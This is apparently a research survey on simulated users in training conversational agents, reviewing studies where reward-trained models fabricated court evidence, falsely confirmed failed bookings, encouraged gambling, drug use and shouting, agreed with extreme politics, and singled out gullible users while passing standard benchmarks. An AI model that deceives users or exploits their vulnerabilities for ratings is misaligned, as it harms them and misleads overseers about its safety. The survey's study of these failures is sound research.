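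The larger models generally changed in the direction each rule predicted, but a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, did not follow the rules consistently. Training it to match the equations reduced its average error on unseen parameter values from 0.237 to 0.175, on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the evidence also affected all the models, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating, which should ignore order. A rule in a prompt therefore only approximates the rule the simulated user follows.

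The update rule also affects what an agent learns. Cheng and colleagues trained small persuaders on a mixture of update rules. These persuaders shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian courts, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. Some evidence suggests that equations can also improve realism. Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's rule to verdicts from 446 real court sessions and put the fitted values into prompts. With these prompts, the stronger models matched real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better than with persona prompts.

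### What the user writes back

An agent can learn who is easy to influence and what to try next from both the content and the style of a user's replies. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared role-playing and fine-tuned simulators on 2,000 tasks. It counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated the user's messages as more likely to be real than simulated. The best role-playing model met this standard only 10.2% of the time. It conveyed its task accurately, but its messages were more polished and exhaustive than those people write. Most fine-tuned simulators sounded more natural but left out parts of the task, and one ended a conversation before conveying everything.

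Gul and colleagues then trained a fine-tuned simulator further, rewarding it both for covering the task and for fooling a detector. Of the conversations it produced, 46.2% were natural, complete and properly ended, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. They had to retrain the detector regularly because, against a fixed one, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns.

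A simulated user who leaves too early cuts off the later rewards that a long-horizon agent would collect, and one who is too articulate makes the agent's work easier. Liu and colleagues instructed their simulated users to state each concern explicitly and in plain language. After training, the persuader asked about the user's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for commitment.

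The persuader's prompt advised it to diagnose first, and a judge model gave extra reward for doing so, although Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as emerging from training without explicit instructions about when to do what. They acknowledge that success partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice. Asking may work less well on real people, who may not know what is holding them back or may not want to tell a chatbot.

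Fine-tuned simulators have a different weakness, which is their training data. Gul and colleagues and Naous and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Such logs probably contain few examples of a chatbot gradually trying to influence someone over many turns, so the simulator can learn little from them about how people would react. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulator reacts plausibly to an agent that behaves differently from the ones in its training data. Training for a long horizon can produce such an agent. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator can also affect how people later rate the assistant trained with it.

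### How the user gives feedback

Ordinary fine-tuned simulators only write messages, so Naous and colleagues trained some that also produce a hidden evaluation at each turn, including a first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label for the user's reaction. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the training examples by inferring evaluations from real conversations, and instructed it to consider only what a user could observe. This restriction suits a study of manipulation, because an investor who cannot check the closure rate should not give the chatbot a lower rating for getting it wrong.

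On 4,000 conversations held out from training, the simulators' ratings had rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.45 with the reference ratings. Untrained role-playing versions of the same models reached 0.37 to 0.42. Gemini itself reached 0.49, but it had also written the reference ratings, so its lead is hard to interpret. Compared with ordinary fine-tuned simulators, those with hidden evaluations also missed more of the turns where real users had criticised the assistant, which leaves an agent freer to manipulate the simulated user.

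Liu and colleagues got feedback from a role-playing user by copying the conversation after each turn and asking the user three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it had become more open to the proposal. Each answer got a score $s = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$, where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. The reward for a turn was half the change in the average score. The final decision also earned a reward, from 3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, plus or minus the judge's score.

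None of the questions asks whether the user felt pressured, although Liu and colleagues note that such a question could be added. Pressure therefore lowers the persuader's reward only if it makes the other answers or the final decision worse. The answers also tend to jump between extremes. In 83.3% of readings, the score was above 0.95 or below −0.95, meaning the simulated user was almost certain one way or the other. Gradual progress therefore earns little reward until the user switches its answer.

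The resulting persuader won full acceptance from 52% of simulated users played by Qwen3-14B, the model it had trained on. With the same profiles and rules, the figure was 75% when GPT-5.6 Luna played the users and 45% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The designer's choice of language model therefore affects how easily the simulated users are persuaded, even if that choice is based on cost.

### How susceptibility sets the break-even point

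In the restaurant example, an influence attempt always succeeded. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $p$, and that after a failure the user stays cautious and the chatbot goes back to earning 1 per turn. With the same ratings as before, the attempt loses 1 at the start and gains an average of $0.5p$ in each of the remaining $H-1$ turns, so it pays only if

$$0.5\,p\,(H-1) > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad H > 1 + \frac{2}{p}$$

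When success is certain ($p = 1$), the break-even point is three turns, as before. At $p = 0.5$ it is five turns, at $p = 0.25$ it is nine, and at $p = 0.1$ it is 21. The designer's choice of $p$ therefore determines the horizon at which manipulation becomes worthwhile. An experiment comparing horizons of three and ten turns should find manipulation only at ten if $p = 0.25$, and at neither if $p = 0.1$.

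Letting the chatbot try again after a failure doesn't lower the break-even point, because a second attempt has fewer turns left in which to pay off. A user who resents a failed attempt can raise it considerably. If failure lowers every later rating by $d$, the condition becomes

$$(H-1)\,\bigl(0.5\,p - (1-p)\,d\bigr) > 1$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the break-even point rises from five turns to six. With $p = 0.1$, the expected loss from resentment exceeds the expected gain from influence, however long the horizon. A designer who forgets to make users resent failed manipulation can therefore create an incentive to manipulate that wouldn't otherwise exist.

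Average susceptibility isn't enough to predict the result either. Suppose that one user in ten always gives in, the others never do, and failed attempts cause no resentment. If the chatbot can't tell the users apart, influence is worthwhile only at horizons above 21 turns. If the susceptible users reveal themselves in their first message, the chatbot can target them, and influence is worthwhile above three turns. Williams and colleagues made some of their simulated users gullible on purpose, so this kind of targeting may be possible in their setup.

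The particular horizon at which manipulation appears in such an experiment says nothing about people unless $p$ and $d$ come from measurements of people.

### Neutral and stubborn courts

The effect of a simulated user's scepticism depends on what it is sceptical about. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in the Old Bailey cases. The prosecutor sees the case's full list of evidence and has three turns to persuade the court, played by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After each turn, the court reports a probability of guilt $\mu_t$. The reward is the total belief shift plus a small score $r_f$ for correct formatting:

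$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

The neutral court starts at $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and the stubborn one at 0.1. The stubborn court's prompt also has instructions to update reluctantly, ignore mere rhetoric and require specific, well-supported proof. The prosecutor's instructions include being honest about what it presents.

Wei and colleagues used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. A judge model checked each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues classed 11 of these as misaligned, including false information (inventing evidence), misrepresentation (distorting real evidence) and belief coercion (the prosecutor dictating what probability or verdict the court should reach).

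After 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor, Qwen3-4B, used false information in 73% of conversations when trained against the neutral court and in nearly all when trained against the stubborn one. With stubborn courts, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.90. The larger prosecutor, Qwen3-8B, also reached 0.86. Both models also fabricated more after training in two other settings, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

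The more sceptical court produced more lies, whereas in the restaurant example, lower susceptibility meant that manipulation took longer to become worthwhile. The results differ because only manipulation became less effective in the restaurant example, while the stubborn court discounts all weak arguments, including honest ones, and is moved by specific proof. The real evidence in a case may not include such proof, but the prosecutor can always invent some. Designers therefore need to set susceptibility separately for each kind of influence, including honest argument. The two courts also differ in starting belief and instructions, so the experiment can't show which of these increased the fabrication.

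The prompt also made it unusually safe for the prosecutor to lie. Wei and colleagues told both courts that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The court doesn't see the full list of evidence, so it can't check what the prosecutor says. In one conversation, a trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the trial records end in 1913. A human juror would probably find this suspicious, but a simulated court that follows its instructions has to accept it.

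To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 conversations from untrained and differently prompted prosecutors facing the stubborn court.

Some prompts allowed only a single strategy. For each strategy, the researchers calculated the correlation between its use and the court's final belief, after removing average differences between cases and between combinations of prompt and model. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations. Logical appeals, which the researchers classed as acceptable, also correlated with larger shifts in belief. The reward thus gave the prosecutor no reason to avoid dishonesty, though it didn't favour dishonesty in general. A strategy can also correlate with belief because it is often used alongside another strategy that causes the shift.

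The prosecutors did not always recognise the evidence they invented as false. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether fabricated claims were true, later versions of a prosecutor said yes more often than earlier versions did, especially in the middle of the trial. Training a prosecutor to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly reduced its use of misaligned strategies. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy cut the number of these strategies by more than half, but the belief shift then improved by only about 27%.

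These counts depend on the judge model. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 conversations, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own. The conversations also came only from untrained prosecutors and ones trained with penalties, not from the prosecutors trained on belief shift alone, whose fabrications are the main result.

### A user with explicit beliefs

To build a simulated user that changes as people do, researchers need to know how beliefs change during a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Each participant rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued for the other side. Participants repeated the rating after every message and again at the end. The study covers 255 conversations, including 106 about participants' own decisions,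 such as whether to leave a job.

GPT-5 shifted people's beliefs more than a control conversation about an unrelated topic did. This was true for standard claims (32 people), personal decisions (106) and spoken conversations (24). But the control group had only nine people, so it is uncertain how much beliefs would shift without any attempt to influence them.

In a separate group of 84 people, Moore and colleagues found two patterns. About half of the participants barely changed their views, with an average shift of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The others shifted by 0.437 on average, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. If influence fades like this, a simulated user whose initial reaction never fades will make manipulation look more rewarding than it is. However, everyone in this group discussed the same claim, that social media are making people stupid, and the two patterns mainly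 reflect how far people's views shifted.

Moore and colleagues then built a structured simulator. It stores the user's beliefs in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked claims with probabilities. The belief that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, can support the belief that social media are making people stupid. At each turn, the simulator goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments. It scores how far each one supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
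2. An equation updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the user's reply from the new probabilities and the conversation so far.

In the second step, each argument pushes on the beliefs it concerns with a force $f = r\phi/3$. Here $r$ is the argument's relevance to the belief, and $\phi$ is its rhetorical strength for this user. Some simulated users respond only to logic, some only to emotion and some only to authority. The argument's direction is $u = 2s - 1$, where $s$ is its support for the persuader's side, from 0 to 1. The simulator multiplies the odds of the belief by $1 + fu$ if $u$ is positive and divides them by $1 + f|u|$ if $u$ is negative. The probabilities of linked beliefs then change too.

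For example, an argument with a force of 0.5 and support of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 1.4. If the investor had given the restaurant a 40% chance of surviving, the argument would raise it to 48%. An argument with no rhetorical strength changes nothing.

Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two role-playing ones. One was an ordinary language model, and the other had the same network described in its prompt but no equation to update the network.

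| Test | Structured | Ordinary role-playing | Role-playing with network in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance bias | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement from mere repetition | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Rank of the repeating persuader, out of six | 6th | 2nd | 1st |
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |

Stance bias measures whether a simulated user is easier to persuade in one direction. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue for and against the same claim to users with mirrored starting beliefs, then averaged the difference in how far the users moved. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the role-playing user with the network in its prompt moved by 0.92 towards yes and not at all towards no. If an agent trained on such a user learned to push people towards one side, this could simply reflect the simulated user's bias.

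The repetition test compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only restates in every turn that the claim is true or false. The ordinary role-playing user started with a belief of about 3% that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5 left that belief almost unchanged, while repetition raised it to 92%. A further comparison ranked the repeating persuader against five leading language models on 27 claims, with 405 conversations for each pairing of persuader and simulator. The repeating persuader came first or second with the role-playing users and last with the structured one.

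An agent trained on one of these role-playing users could therefore learn that repeating itself works better than arguing. Describing the network in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the update rule caused the difference. But that rule was likely to resist repetition anyway, because it gives little force to a bare restatement, which contains little logic, emotion or authority. The ranking shows that the choice of simulator can reverse a result, but it doesn't show how strongly people respond to repetition, because none of the human groups faced the repeating persuader.

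The evidence that the structured user is more realistic is also limited. GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores, and real people scored 80.0, slightly lower than the structured simulator. Gul and colleagues found that language models are unreliable judges of whether a simulated user's messages sound natural. The comparison reportedly used 50 human conversations, but the group they came from contained only 32.

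A more direct test compared outcomes for simulated users and people who started with similar beliefs. The average errors were 0.1429 for the structured user, 0.1450 and 0.1454 for the two role-playing users, and 0.1507 for predicting one person's outcome from another's. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result because the differences are small and the human data cover only one claim.

The network doesn't come from human data either. One language model proposed the beliefs and the links between them, and another supplied the probabilities. The simulated users who respond only to authority are a poor match for the people in the study. In the standard group, GPT-5's appeals to its own authority were associated with smaller belief shifts, and Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in an older dataset of 750 conversations.

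Moore and colleagues did not include trust in the user's state, which is the most important gap for research on horizons. A long-horizon agent trained on this simulator would gain nothing from building trust over several turns, even if that strategy works on people.

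## Training agents on feedback from vulnerable simulated users

Williams and colleagues simulate users with a language model that reads the conversation and a few sentences about what the user wants, then predicts how the user would rate the agent's latest reply. These users are much simpler than the structured one that Moore and colleagues built, because they have no stored beliefs and no rule for changing them. Agents trained on the predicted ratings encouraged drug use, lied about bookings and praised political violence. How much of this behavior came from the agents' incentives depends on what the researchers had told the simulated users to like.

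### Four kinds of conversation

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the agent, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. Williams and colleagues put it in four environments, or types of conversation, where they expected training on ratings to cause harm.

In the therapy environment, the user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, and the agent also sees notes on the user's history and character. In the booking environment, the user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the agent's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. In the advice environment, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. In the political environment, the user asks a question whose wording reveals an ideology.

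| Environment | Turns | What the simulated user rewards | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Approval of the harmful habit | Encourage the habit, even if it is violence or theft |
| Booking | 2 | A reply that mentions no error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | 2 | Replies that suit the user's mood, which is good after the risky action | Leave out the risks, so that more users act |
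| Politics | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings, 3,200 for each topic and type of user. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user, rating the agent's replies in three environments and writing the follow-up messages in the two-turn ones. In the advice environment, GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings because the researchers found Llama too unrealistic there.

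GPT-4o-mini also scored, from 1 to 5, how likely the user was to take the risky action. A program converted the score to a probability and used it to decide randomly whether the user acted. The published formula applies a logistic function to the score. This would give even a score of 1 a 73% chance of action, so the code may rescale the score first.

### How the ratings train the agent

Each round of training has four steps:

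1. The agent holds a batch of new conversations.
2. The feedback model rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. A reply with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 earns 7.4.
3. A program labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
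4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. In most runs they sampled 160 openings per environment in each round, a sixteenth of which is only ten conversations. They chose KTO because it can learn from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which companies already collect. Many other methods need two replies to the same message. They derived the labels from ratings because language models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally.

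KTO applies a conversation's label to every reply in it. In the two-turn environments, the first reply's label therefore depends on the second rating as well as its own, which makes the optimization horizon two turns. The horizon is one turn in the therapy and political environments. Horizon and conversation length are always equal in these experiments. An exploratory attempt at horizons of up to ten turns was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm.

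In one appendix, Williams and colleagues describe a conversation's score as the sum of its ratings, and in another as their average. This makes no difference when all conversations have the same length, but in the booking environment the simulated user can leave early. A sum would then reward the agent for keeping the user talking, while an average would not.

### What the agents learned

Before training, the agent behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because KTO finds better-rated replies only through random variation in what the agent writes, and a safety-trained model seldom endorses drug use by chance. They suggest KTO is good at picking up subtle differences between acceptable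 replies. A reply slightly more sympathetic to drug use may earn a slightly better rating, so the agent may start the next round slightly more sympathetic.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling her pharmacy's medication to buy lottery tickets. The trained agent calls the plan clever and tells her she is only borrowing against her future winnings. In the booking environment, the agent learned to invent confirmations, question whether the user should go at all, or carry on as if the tool had not failed. In the advice environment, it greatly increased the share of users who took the risky action, mostly by leaving out the drawbacks.

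GPT-4o-mini judged most of these outcomes by scoring each conversation for harm or dishonesty from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above the midpoint as problematic. The advice environment didn't need a judge because the program recorded whether the user acted.

Some of the behaviour carried over to situations outside training. An agent trained only in the advice environment consistently lied about failed bookings. This suggests that training can produce a more general habit of telling users what earns a good rating, though not every pair of environments showed this effect.

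Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with three agents from Google's Gemma-2 family, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again rose significantly. An earlier version of the experiment, which used a different training algorithm, gave similar results, though the agents learned more slowly and less reliably. The result therefore doesn't depend on one agent or one algorithm, but it could still depend on the simulated users, because the Gemma agents faced the same Llama and GPT-4o-mini raters with the same instructions. All of these agents are small models from 2024, far weaker than current ones.

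The researchers tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data to the training set and having another language model remove harmful conversations from it. Both methods helped in some environments, but neither was reliable. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the agent from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the simulated user still rewarded the same things, so the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead.

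### Singling out vulnerable users

In the basic version of the therapy environment, every user rewards the agent for approving of the habit. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic because many people in therapy would prefer difficult truths, so they created two groups of users. "Gameable" users reward approval, and the others reward replies that discourage the habit. The notes the agent sees describe gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

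When only 2% of users were gameable, the agent still learned to encourage harmful habits in that group, while it treated the other 98% appropriately. The researchers showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When Mateo was described with traits such as openness to feedback, the agent praised him for recognising the problem and asked about its causes. When he was described as believing the chatbot was infallible, the agent advised him to shout more often and with more passion.

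Standard benchmarks did not detect this agent's harmful behavior. It scored 0.13 on a benchmark of how far a user's stated opinion sways a model's factual answers, compared with 0.14 before training, and 0.10 on a toxicity benchmark, compared with 0.12 before training. An agent trained only on gameable therapy users scored worse, at 0.21 and 0.18. The benchmark questions don't contain the notes that trigger the harmful replies, so an agent that harms only a small group can look as safe as the original model.

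It is possible that the word "gullible" gave the game away, since a language model already associates gullibility with being easy to exploit. Later experiments replaced this cue with others, in populations where half of the users were gameable:

- When the groups differed only in whether their notes suggested a liking for red or for blue, the agent learned to target the red group, and did so faster than with the original traits.
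- With no notes and a fairly clear difference in the opening messages, it also learned faster than before.
- With no notes and only a subtle difference, it struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but managed better in two.
- When the openings were identical and only the conversation could reveal the group, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

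The colour result is good evidence that the agent learned whom to target from the ratings, rather than from what it already associated with gullibility. The researchers suggest that the original traits may even have slowed learning, because a safety-trained model may be more careful with someone it has been told is gullible. The identical openings show that a second turn can help an agent exploit users simply by giving it time to find out who they are. This effect comes from conversation length and could occur even if training counted only the next rating.

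These checks do not show that an agent can find rare vulnerable users from faint cues. The 2% result relied on notes that practically identified the gameable users, and the subtler cues appeared only where half of the users were gameable. Suppose encouraging a bad investment gains one rating point with a gameable investor and loses one with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the expected rating if, given the cue, the investor is more than 50% likely to be gameable. If half of all investors are gameable, a cue only slightly more common among them is enough, but if 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other investors.

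The researchers also had a trained agent write out its reasoning before it replied. The agent almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely described exploiting the user's weakness. This reasoning is weak evidence about intent, because the agent was instructed to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal, and because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer.

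### What the researchers put in by hand

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) explained that the team itself had decided which simulated users could be gamed. Its choices went well beyond the notes on the users' characters.

In the therapy environment, the feedback model's instructions specify what each group of users likes. In the overspending version, a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while a user in the other group would like to hear the opposite. Both hate replies that refuse to engage with them. The instructions already call for a high rating for approval, so the simulated user doesn't have to find the flattery convincing.

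Williams and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "gullible" users are not gullible in how they rate replies. These users reward only approval of the harmful action they are already leaning towards, so an agent would gain nothing by trying to trick them into a different opinion. In the terms used earlier for the restaurant investor, they are close to 100% susceptible to approval and close to 0% susceptible to everything else.

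In the booking environment, the tool always fails, and the researchers tell the feedback model that the user doesn't like errors, so an honest agent can't satisfy the user. The agent's instructions forbid it to give ticket details that didn't come from a successful tool call, so an agent that invents a booking is breaking a rule. But the researchers also tell the agent that "if you don't mention the error, the user will not know", so it doesn't have to work out for itself that the user wouldn't notice.

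The most artificial assumption is in the advice environment, where a user who takes the risky action always has a good experience and then reports it to the agent. For example, a user who skips a dose of medication after an organ transplant comes back happy. The feedback model is instructed to treat the user as emotional and to rate replies according to how the user feels. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed good experiences and the constant booking failures are somewhat unrealistic.

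The instructions for the political environment describe a user who prefers replies that match their ideology, as many people probably do. But the researchers expected especially problematic replies for only one of the four simulated ideologies, so the average across this environment combines quite different degrees of harm.

As expected under these rules, harmful replies earn the highest ratings, but nobody scripted their details. In one booking conversation, a user mentions that subtitles might be tiring, and an agent trained with the filter uses this to suggest trying a shorter film before buying a festival pass.

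### How far a small minority supports the result

Williams and colleagues use the 2% result to answer doubts about realism, since it suggests that a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies is enough for an agent to learn to give them. This is a good defence of the claim that such harm is possible, but it still requires that the agent can recognise those users from what it sees and that their conversations are numerous enough to affect training. A company with millions of users could easily have enough of these conversations. Whether the agent can recognise the users depends on how much it remembers about each person and how openly people reveal what they want to hear.

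The defence works better for some environments than for others. Carroll points out that in the booking environment all users are gameable in a sense, since nobody can see the failed tool call, so the result doesn't require a vulnerable minority. It depends on when users rate the chatbot. A traveller may be pleased if they rate it immediately, but will not be if they rate it after arriving at a hotel without a reservation. Counting later ratings could discourage this kind of lie, as it discourages clickbait.

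In the advice environment, a real agent would need to predict who will enjoy a risky action, at least at first. Williams and colleagues concede that this depends on how predictable such experiences are and on what the agent knows. In the simulation, the agent didn't need to make this prediction, because every user who took the risky action was happy.

The defence doesn't support claims about the size of the effect, because the researchers chose the share of gameable users, the strength of their preferences and the clarity of the cues. They say that measuring how often the behaviour occurs in real use would take experiments there. The defence also doesn't support a comparison between horizons, because the two-turn environments have different topics, users and rating rules from the one-turn ones, and any of these could explain a difference in results.

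Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They suggest that this training could have caused the behaviour in one case. That fits the claim that such training can cause harmful behaviour, but with so few cases we can't separate its effect from that of the platforms' other features.

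### Exploiting a rating without changing the user

Most of these simulated users undergo no lasting change. In the therapy and political environments, the user starts out wanting approval and gives one rating, and then the conversation ends. In Carroll and colleagues' model, such a conversation contains only the user's starting state $\theta_0$. Every policy produces the same path of cognitive states, so there is no influence incentive in the formal sense, however harmful the replies are.

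Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish this behaviour, which they call "feedback gaming", from "feedback tampering", a term they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in the user's values. Their agents mostly exploit what users already reward, though the researchers add that one could also describe the behaviour mathematically as changing the user's reward function.

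The booking environment comes closer to influence, because a user who trusts the agent's claim ends up with a false belief. But nobody measured that belief, and the simulated user never discovers the truth. In the advice environment, the agent's first reply affects what the user does and how the user feels when giving the second rating. This is the only one of the four environments where the agent gains by first changing the user's situation and mood, and the change lasts only one turn. This change doesn't show that the user has come to value risk more or would make the same choice a week later.

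The results therefore fit the prediction that immediate flattery can appear at any horizon if it earns a good rating. They provide little evidence about an agent that accepts poor ratings for several turns while it builds trust or changes what someone wants.

### Training on simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a less leading design, in that they didn't tell their simulated audiences to reward anything harmful. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, biographies of candidates for the US Congress and news articles to work from, and instructed them to stay faithful to these sources.

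GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people. Each read two messages, explained their thoughts and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. El and Zou then trained the writer to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the writer also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. There was one round of training and no conversation, so the optimization horizon was a single message.

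The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained writer's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points. The other rows give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections: gain | 3.0 | 4.9 |
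| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: gain | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Most of the harmful behaviours became more common, but many of the changes are small. In a test set of 1,024 products, each model produced only three or four more pitches containing misrepresentation. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, or about three percentage points. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, even though its posts became more popular.

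Some of the paired results in El and Zou's summary combine figures from different training runs. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, but the 22.3% increase in disinformation paired with it comes from Qwen trained by imitation alone. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing both come from Llama, but from different training methods. The social media figures come from a single run.

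The measures are also narrower than their names suggest. A message counts as disinformation if it contains a number that isn't in the source, such as 80 deaths in a bombing where the article reported at least 78. It counts as populist if it uses phrases such as "take back". Human checks of 20 messages per measure mostly matched GPT-4o's labels, although GPT-4o missed some cases of unsafe encouragement.

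The choice of simulated audience considerably affected the results. Members of the main audience had short biographies, some of them of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained writers again won more often. Averaged over both models and both training methods, populism rose by 19.3%, compared with 9.8% with the first audience, and misrepresentation rose by 18.0%, compared with 29.1%. Election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, whereas with the first audience they had risen by 25.4% and 22.1% respectively.

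Populism and misrepresentation are therefore the more robust results. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to all kinds of people, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement may depend on features found only in the biographies. Neither audience could check a message against its source, so an invented detail could win support without any risk of discovery, as in the simulated court of Wei and colleagues.

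El and Zou also tested one of their models, Llama, on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and the same 49 pairs recurred.

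The human test supports the claim that training on a simulated audience can make pitches more appealing to people. It can't show that people reward deception, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained writer's pitches as misleading, which would be about one of the 49. Participants may have preferred livelier writing. El and Zou suggest repeating the training with feedback from real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and give lower ratings to claims they recognise as false.

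## Comparing short and long horizons in simulation

The main experiments of Williams and colleagues were not designed to compare horizons. To isolate the horizon's effect, researchers would have to train agents on the same conversations and change only how many future ratings count. The few experiments that come close involve recommender systems or agents without a user.

### Changing only the horizon

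Suppose that every conversation with the restaurant investor lasts $N = 10$ turns and that the investor rates every reply. Let $r_t$ be the rating in turn $t$, counting from turn 0. With a horizon of $H$, the reward for the reply in turn $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m, \qquad m = \min(t+H,\,N)-1$$

Each reply gets credit only for its own rating when $H = 1$, whereas the first reply gets credit for all ten ratings when $H = 10$. Either agent could flatter the investor for four turns before recommending the restaurant, but only the long-horizon agent gets credit for how the flattery affects later ratings.

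Some training methods already have a setting for the optimization horizon. *CollabLLM* (2025) estimates the value of a reply by simulating the conversation that follows, and a window size limits how many further turns count. *UserRL* (2025) includes an option that adds discounted later rewards to each turn's own reward.

Both agents should start from the same model and train on the same simulated users, with equal numbers of conversations and updates. Researchers should also rescale the rewards, because a sum of ten ratings is larger than a single rating and could change the model more at each update. Even then, the long-horizon agent could look harmless because it has learned less. If ratings vary randomly and independently from turn to turn, a sum of ten varies about 3.2 times as much as one rating, which makes the effect of a single reply harder to detect.

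The last turn is a useful check because both agents train on the same single rating there, with no later ratings to count. If the horizon matters because influencing the user early raises later ratings, the agents should differ mainly in the earlier turns.

### Controls for the user and the training

A simulated user whom the agent cannot influence can serve as a negative control, a case in which the effect under study should not occur. In a structured simulator, researchers can switch off the rule that updates the user's beliefs and preferences. With a role-playing user, they can have a fresh copy rate each reply without seeing the earlier ones. Such a user may still reward flattery, but flattery in one turn can't raise the ratings in later turns. If the long-horizon agent still manipulates this user more than the short-horizon agent does, something other than influence must explain the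 difference.

*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator for recommender systems that could be used to compare short and long horizons. In one example, good content makes users more interested in its topic, and some topics have better content than others. A recommender can therefore gain in the long run by nudging users towards the topics with better content, even if users are less engaged at first. Researchers can set users' interests to stay fixed or change at different speeds, and they can vary the horizon separately. The paper suggests both experiments, but its results for this example compare recommenders that use different amounts of the user's history.

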